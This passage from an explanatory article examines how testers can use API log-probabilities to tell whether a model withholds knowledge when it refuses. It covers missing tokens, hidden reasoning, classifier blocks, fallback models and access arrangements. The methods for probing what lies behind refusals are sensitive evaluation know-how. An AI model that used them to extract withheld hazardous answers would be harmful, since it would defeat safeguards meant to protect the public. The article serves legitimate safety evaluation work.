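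Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 for their logits, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Gemini 2.0 used FP32. A provider might not want competitors to know such details, but they are much less sensitive than a copy of a model layer.

The finding also affects how precisely a tester can read the list. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.125 apart. If a model's logits fall in that range, two tokens have either exactly the same probability or probabilities that differ by at least 13%, since *e*^0.125 is about 1.13. Two answers that are nearly equal inside the model could therefore be tied in the list, and their order would not show which one the model favours. The gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney" in the earlier example is a factor of 20, far too large for rounding to matter. A tester who counts how often the correct answer ranks just above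 a close foil should check for ties first.

### The case for keeping access

The main argument for offering logprobs is that customers otherwise have little way of knowing what they are using. A provider can change the model behind a name, or how it runs that model, without telling anyone. Chauvin and his co-authors developed a cheap way to detect such changes. They send a very short prompt at regular intervals, request one output token and track the average logprobs. A sudden shift in the average indicates a change. Checking GPT-4.1 every hour costs about $0.14 a year.

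The method detected several changes that providers hadn't disclosed. Chauvin also describes one that a provider did announce. In January 2026, Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. A tester who missed the announcement would have attributed the new model's knowledge to the old one.

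Such changes could ruin a test that compares refused questions with matched harmless ones. If the provider updates the model between the two sets, the comparison may reflect the update and not the refusal. A tester with logprobs can check for this by repeating one harmless prompt throughout the test and comparing its logprobs each time.

OpenAI's responses included a fingerprint, a code identifying the configuration of the system that produced them, which gave customers a more direct way to tell when something had changed. The company has now deprecated the fingerprint, along with a setting meant to make repeated requests give the same result, so independent checks are more valuable.

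Chauvin and his co-authors also developed a way to detect model changes through APIs that return only text. They try thousands of short prompts to find ones where the first token of the reply differs between repeated requests. On these prompts, the model gives its top tokens nearly equal probabilities, so even a small change to the model is likely to alter how often each token appears. They searched for such prompts on 93 API endpoints from 38 providers, using 3,000 requests for each endpoint. The method is more expensive than tracking logprobs but works on almost any API. A provider could reasonably reply that customers can monitor its models without logprobs, but this wouldn't help a tester who wants to see the alternatives to a refusal.

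Chauvin proposes that providers support logprobs especially for open-weight models and for models behind the frontier, where he considers model stealing no threat. The argument is strong for open-weight models, because anyone can download the final layer and an attacker has nothing to steal. The host may still want to hide its number format, but customers have a good reason to ask about it, because a host can save money by running a model at lower precision than its developer intended.

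The argument is less certain for older or smaller closed models. GPT-3.5-turbo was well behind the frontier when Carlini and colleagues published, since OpenAI had already released GPT-4. The researchers and OpenAI still agreed to keep its hidden dimension private. Details of an old model can still be worth protecting because the company may use the same design in later models.

The proposal would also do little to help testers find knowledge that a model withholds. With an open-weight model, a tester can run the weights directly and read every logit, including those for answers the tester supplies, so logprobs from a host are mainly useful for checking the host. The proposal is least demanding for frontier models, whose knowledge matters most for safety.

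Providers could instead give approved outsiders fuller access. OpenAI has done similar things before. In its old documentation, it invited customers who needed more than five logprobs to get in touch and describe their use. Since August 2026, it has offered approved security researchers two tiers of access to its models for defensive work. For the research that led to the restrictions, Carlini and his co-authors got OpenAI's permission before testing its models, confirmed the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-turbo with the company, and then destroyed the data.

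## How do the access limits change what the test can show?

A tester sees only a small part of a hosted model's probabilities, and often none of them. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested logprobs from 710 endpoints (each one model at one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Only 164, or 23%, returned any. Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 tokens per position, xAI returned 8 and the other providers returned 20. An answer outside the returned list still has some probability, so the tester has to decide how to treat missing answers.

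### A missing token has a maximum probability

In the example about the capital of Washington state, suppose the API returns only five tokens: "I" (0.90), "Sorry" (0.05), "C" (0.020), "Unfortunately" (0.010) and "A" (0.004). Options B and D are missing. Giving them a probability of 0 would be a mistake, because the list shows only that neither is likelier than "A". Each has a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.004, which puts limits on the option share for "C" (Olympia):

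lowest share = 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004) = 0.625

highest share = 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.004) = 0.833

The full list gave 0.69, which lies inside this range. The tester loses precision but still knows that "C" came first, because every value in the range is above 0.004, the most any other option could have.

The leftover probability sets another limit. The five tokens add up to 0.984, so all the others together have 0.016. That doesn't help here, because B and D can have at most 0.008 between them anyway, but it can when many options are missing. In general, let *S* be the total for the visible options, *u* the number of missing ones, *m* the probability of the last token on the list and *R* the leftover probability. Then

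*p*("C") / (*S* + min(*um*, *R*)) ≤ share of "C" ≤ *p*("C") / *S*

Now suppose the same five tokens came back for a different question, and the correct option was B. B's probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.004, so it could be the sixth most likely token in the vocabulary or the least likely. Its share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.14 (0.004 / 0.028). The tester knows that the model preferred C, but not whether B nearly tied with A or had no support.

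A stronger refusal can push every answer letter off the list of tokens the API returns. If all five returned tokens were refusal openings and the last had a probability of 0.001, each letter would have at most 0.001. The correct option's share of the letters' combined probability could then be anywhere from 0 to 1. A longer list helps only if it includes the letters. If even the twentieth token has almost no probability, as with Gemma4-31B on maths problems, a missing letter would be extremely unlikely to appear in a reply, but its share would be just as uncertain.

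### How researchers treat the missing probability

Chauvin and colleagues compare average logprobs over repeated requests, but a token near the bottom of the list may appear in some replies and not in others. Treating a missing token as having probability 0 would make its average logprob minus infinity. They therefore give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher. This is a cautious choice for detecting changes in a model, but it could overstate the probability of a withheld answer. If B were correct in the example above, the rule would assign it a probability of 0.004, the highest it could have.

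The "other" entry that Toney-Wails and Wails used for the leftover probability avoids assigning it to any particular token. They needed it to calculate entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

With "other" as a single entry, the Washington list has an entropy of 0.66 bits. If the leftover 0.016 were split evenly among 16 tokens, the entropy would be 0.72 bits. The researchers expect their values to be slight underestimates for this reason, and because the API returns nothing about the answers a model didn't write.

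The underestimate can be large when a model has many plausible answers. The entropy calculated from twenty tokens and one "other" entry can't exceed log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits, at one position. An evenly random choice would exceed that for seven of the paper's ten prompts, including 7.96 bits for picking a country. The paper's main finding doesn't depend on this, because the models' favourite answers were far too likely for a random choice. But a tester who sees an "other" entry of 0.016 can't tell whether the correct answer has most of that probability or none of it.

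Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, used a stricter rule and tested only models with available logprobs. They asked seven models to choose a number from 0 to 30 in two games, one about taking from a shared resource and the other about contributing to a common fund. Some prompts had a number already filled in, and the researchers measured how much this raised that number's probability. They needed the probabilities of all the likely choices, so they required logprobs and requested the top five tokens at each position.

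Some tokenizers split a two-digit number into two tokens. For these, the researchers multiplied the probabilities at successive positions:

*P*("23") = *p*("2") × *p*("3" after "2")

They counted a single digit as a complete answer only if the reply ended there.

This calculation needs more than one ordinary reply. If the model writes "18", the second list covers only the digits that could follow "1". To see the probabilities for 20 to 29, a tester has to fix the opening of the reply as "2". The researchers left out Qwen3-235B because its provider limited the use of fixed openings, which suggests that they relied on this method for at least some of the other models.

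This is a serious obstacle when a model declines. Suppose a tester asks for the atomic number of gold, which is 79, and the model's reply begins with "I". The list for the first token may include "7", but "7" could also begin 70 to 78, or be the whole answer. The tester would need the list of tokens that could follow "7" to distinguish these, but the API doesn't return it because the reply continued from "I".

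### Why a refusal makes high coverage impossible

For each combination of model and prompt, Montero-Porras and colleagues added up the probabilities of the valid answers visible in the top five. If this coverage was below 0.90, they excluded the case from any analysis that needed the full distribution, and they never filled in missing values.

The rule favours models that strongly prefer one answer. If a model found all 31 numbers equally likely and each was a single token, five of them would have a coverage of only 0.16. In practice the models usually had clear preferences. One table of 56 results is missing only three, because of low coverage or the provider's limit on the number of requests.

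Those models were willing to answer. When a model is about to decline, the refusal and the answers compete for the same probability:

coverage ≤ 1 − refusal probability

Coverage of 0.90 therefore requires a refusal probability of 0.10 or less. In the Washington example, "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" have a combined probability of 0.96. The visible options have a coverage of 0.024, and a longer list could not raise it above 0.04. A tester who applied the 0.90 rule would discard every question the model was likely to refuse.

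A better rule for declined questions is to check whether the list shows which option is most likely. One visible option is enough, because the highest option on the list must be at least as likely as any that are missing, although adding up variants such as "C" and "c" can complicate this. If no option is visible, the question is undecided.

The undecided questions should stay in the results. Suppose a tester asks 200 questions that the model declines. The correct option leads on 70, a wrong one leads on 90, and no option is visible on the other 40. The correct option therefore leads on between 35% and 55% of the questions. Against a control model that guesses right 33% of the time, the lower figure is barely better than guessing and the higher one is strong evidence of knowledge. Dropping the undecided questions would give 44%, but that assumes they resemble the rest, and they probably don't,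 since the model refused them most firmly.

### Turning reasoning off changes the test

Montero-Porras and colleagues switched off reasoning in the GPT models, because a hidden chain of thought would have changed the probabilities they wanted to measure. Testers who need logprobs from OpenAI's recent models have to do the same, so their tests describe the models with reasoning off, while most users leave it on.

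When reasoning is on, the first visible token comes after the hidden reasoning. The overall chance of a refusal is an average over all the chains of thought the model might write:

*P*(refusal) = Σ *P*(chain) × *P*(refusal after that chain)

Suppose a model decides to decline in 70% of its chains, and then begins its reply with a refusal 99.9% of the time. In the other 30% it decides to answer, and begins with a refusal only 1% of the time. The overall refusal probability is about 0.70, but even if the provider returned logprobs, the first visible list in any single reply would show either 0.999 or 0.01, depending on what the model had already decided. To estimate the overall probability, the tester would have to send the question many times and count the refusals.

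Hidden reasoning could also make an answer harder to interpret. The model might write the capital in its chain of thought and then decline to give it. A high rank at the first visible position could then come partly from copying that text, as it could if the tester had put the answer in the prompt.

A high-ranked answer with reasoning off is still useful evidence that the model has the fact with reasoning on, because both settings use the same weights, assuming that the setting doesn't send the request to a different model. A low rank is weaker evidence about what users could get, since the model produces some facts only after reasoning. The refusal probability may also differ with reasoning on, because the reasoning can include another check of whether the request is acceptable.

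### When a filter blocks the reply or another model writes it

A tester also needs to check that the model itself wrote the refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six recent Claude models with classifiers that can block a request. If a classifier blocks the request before any output, the API still reports success, and the usage record in Anthropic's example shows 412 input tokens and zero output tokens. The response may name a policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity, and Anthropic warns that harmless work in these fields can also trigger the classifiers.

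Other providers signal a block differently. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back a streamed reply while it runs further checks, and no tokens appear if the reply fails them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, "cyber_policy", that can arrive partway through a stream for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't keep. When the Gemini API blocks a request or reply, it returns an error without the blocked content, according to Google's *Safety settings*. These filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses* describes a response with an empty content field.

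A fallback model is easier to overlook because the reply looks normal. Anthropic's customers can ask the API to retry a blocked request on another Claude model. The response then names the model that answered and marks the handoff. In a streamed reply, the block may come partway through, and the second model continues from the first one's text, so a single answer can contain text from both models. If the customer isn't streaming, the API drops the unfinished text and the second model starts over.

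For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic may also send later requests in the same conversation directly to the fallback model. Because no model declined these requests, the replies have no handoff marker, but they still include the name of the model that wrote them. A tester who asked a sensitive question and then a harmless one for comparison could be comparing two models.

OpenAI has also used rerouting. According to its *Cyber Safety*, suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex could go to the less capable GPT-5.2, and the request log showed which model had replied.

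| What happened | What the tester receives | What any log-probabilities describe |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote a refusal | Ordinary text | The model under test |
| A filter blocked the request before any output | An empty reply, an error or a stream that never starts | Nothing |
| A filter interrupted the reply | Partial text, then a stop code or error | The model under test, up to the interruption |
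| A fallback model answered | A normal reply that names another model | The other model |

Evaluation software can hide these differences. Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, lets testers choose fallback models for Claude. If all the models decline, Inspect reports the stop reason as "content_filter". Testers should record the responding model's name and the stop reason with every result.

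Blocked requests shouldn't count as evidence that the model lacks the answer. Suppose a filter blocks 120 of 200 questions and the tester gets a list of tokens for the other 80. If the correct option ranks first on 40 of those, the model scores 50% on the questions it responded to. Counting the blocks as misses would lower the score to 20%. But the 50% doesn't describe the whole topic, because the filter probably blocked the most sensitive questions.

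### How much do the numbers vary?

Identical requests can return slightly different probabilities, because the order in which a processor adds numbers depends on what else it is processing, and rounding makes the total vary with the order.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Beyond Reproducibility* by running the same prompts 50 times alongside changing sets of other prompts. They tested four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and recorded the ten most likely tokens at each position. For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities across the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For about 1%, the difference reached 5 percentage points. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

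An answer that ranks below a refusal usually has a probability near 0, but this variation can still change its option share. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens. If the logit for "C" in the Washington example rose by 0.1 (an invented amount), the token's probability would rise only from 0.020 to 0.022, but its option share would rise from 0.69 to 0.71. A change of that size could reverse the order of two nearly equal answers, but Olympia would still lead.

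Hosted models may vary more than this. Fu and colleagues ran each model on a single processor, which they considered the best case, and variation increased as they processed more prompts together. Large hosted models often need several processors, and a provider may send identical requests to different machines.

Changes in wording can have a much larger effect. In one of the games Montero-Porras and colleagues used, the prompt suggested taking 26 units, a number with no strategic justification. GPT-5.4 gave that choice a probability of 0.27 when the prompt called it "pre-selected", and 0.88 when the prompt said the value had been "pre-filled" and the model could keep it or choose another. If factual questions are even a fraction as sensitive to wording, a tester with a limited number of requests would learn more from trying several wordings than from repeating one.

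The model can also change during a test. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long test would have about a 7% chance of spanning a change. For Fireworks, with 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, the chance would be about 17%. The researchers found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked.

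These counts probably miss many smaller changes. The researchers reported a change only if the average logprob shifted by more than 1 (a factor of 2.7 in probability) and the shift stood out from the endpoint's usual variation. They also had no independent record to check the counts against. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

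A fault may affect only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that worsened Claude's replies and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Asking the refused questions and the harmless comparison questions in random order would spread such a fault over both sets, so it couldn't be mistaken for an effect of refusal.

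### Can an open-weight model stand in for a hosted one?

Testers can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model themselves, since they then see all the probabilities and control the weights. They have to run it themselves because hosts change open-weight models too. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected, 34 affected open-weight models. These changes can be large. In Chauvin's example, Together AI replaced one Mistral model with another.

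An open-weight model is well suited to testing the method. A tester can instruct it to decline harmless questions that it otherwise answers correctly, cut its full list of token log-probabilities to 20 tokens, and count how many correct answers disappear. Estimates of random variation may also apply reasonably well to other models, since Fu and colleagues found similar amounts of variation in Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

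A model's knowledge and the way it divides its probability are much less likely to carry over to another model. When the same prompt suggested 26 units and described that value as pre-selected, GPT-5.4 assigned it a probability of 0.27, GPT-5.4 mini 0.90 and GPT-5.4 nano 0.33, even though all three models come from one developer and one generation. Across developers, the training data and refusal training also differ. An open-weight model that ranks the correct answer just below its refusals therefore shows that the test can work, but not that a hosted model has the same knowledge.

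Limiting a study to models with available logprobs can also make its sample less representative. Montero-Porras and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because they couldn't get their logprobs, and warn that the seven models they tested aren't representative of frontier models. If providers withhold logprobs mainly from their strongest models, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra, published results will mostly describe weaker ones.

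### Access that would give a stronger test

Providers could give selected evaluators more than the public API offers. Each kind of access would answer a different question:

| Access | What it would show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised prompt scoring | The likelihood of any chosen answer, over all its tokens | Knowledge that the output probabilities miss |
| Full logits | The exact rank and share of every token at one position | The later tokens of a long answer, and knowledge that the output probabilities miss |
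| Internal states | Some knowledge that the output probabilities miss | Whether the probe has found a fact or a good guess |
| A version without refusal training | Whether the model gives the answer when it doesn't decline | Whether both versions know the same facts |

A version of the model without refusal training would provide the most direct evidence of withholding. If it answered correctly where the public model declined, the developer had not kept the fact out of the training data. The comparison would need care, because the two versions have different weights and further training can make stored answers easier or harder to produce.

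Supervised prompt scoring would require the provider to disclose much less. Evaluators could submit questions with correct answers and foils, and the provider could run them and return only the number of times the correct answer ranked first. This would solve the missing-token problem without revealing the model's final layer. Returning only a total would also avoid confirming the answer to any particular hazardous question. The evaluators would have to trust that the provider had scored the same model it sells, but they could partly check this by including harmless questions and comparing the logprobs through the public API.

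Providers already offer some customers models with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 doesn't have the classifiers that can block requests to Fable 5. Removing classifiers ensures that any refusal comes from the model, but it doesn't undo the model's refusal training. OpenAI offers access tiers for security researchers and a less restricted service for approved life sciences work. Its pages on these programmes describe which requests customers may make, but don't mention additional log-probabilities.

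Approval also protects the tester, because an automated system could flag a long list of sensitive test questions as attempted misuse. OpenAI warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests to GPT-5, and cuts off their access if they continue, usually after seven days. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a stricter standard for developers' own tests. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risks. The chapter's drafters assumed this would cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

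Appendix 3.2 of the code covers elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that under the appendix, developers must use methods at least as good as the state of the art and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time. Fine-tuning can train a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse, which goes well beyond reading the log-probabilities of alternatives to a refusal.

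Log-probabilities could still help check whether a developer has met this standard. If a model declines many questions in an evaluation and the correct answers consistently rank just below the refusals, its score probably understates its knowledge. The developer would then have reason to repeat the evaluation with a version that doesn't refuse.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 of the code also requires developers to have independent evaluators test their models, unless they can't find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The European Commission was due to have powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, including the power to request access to a model.

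The exemption for similarly safe models depends partly on comparable benchmark results. If a benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, a model that withholds hazardous knowledge can get the same score as one that never learned it. The two would then look equally safe from their scores alone, even though a user who got past the refusals could get the knowledge from only the first.
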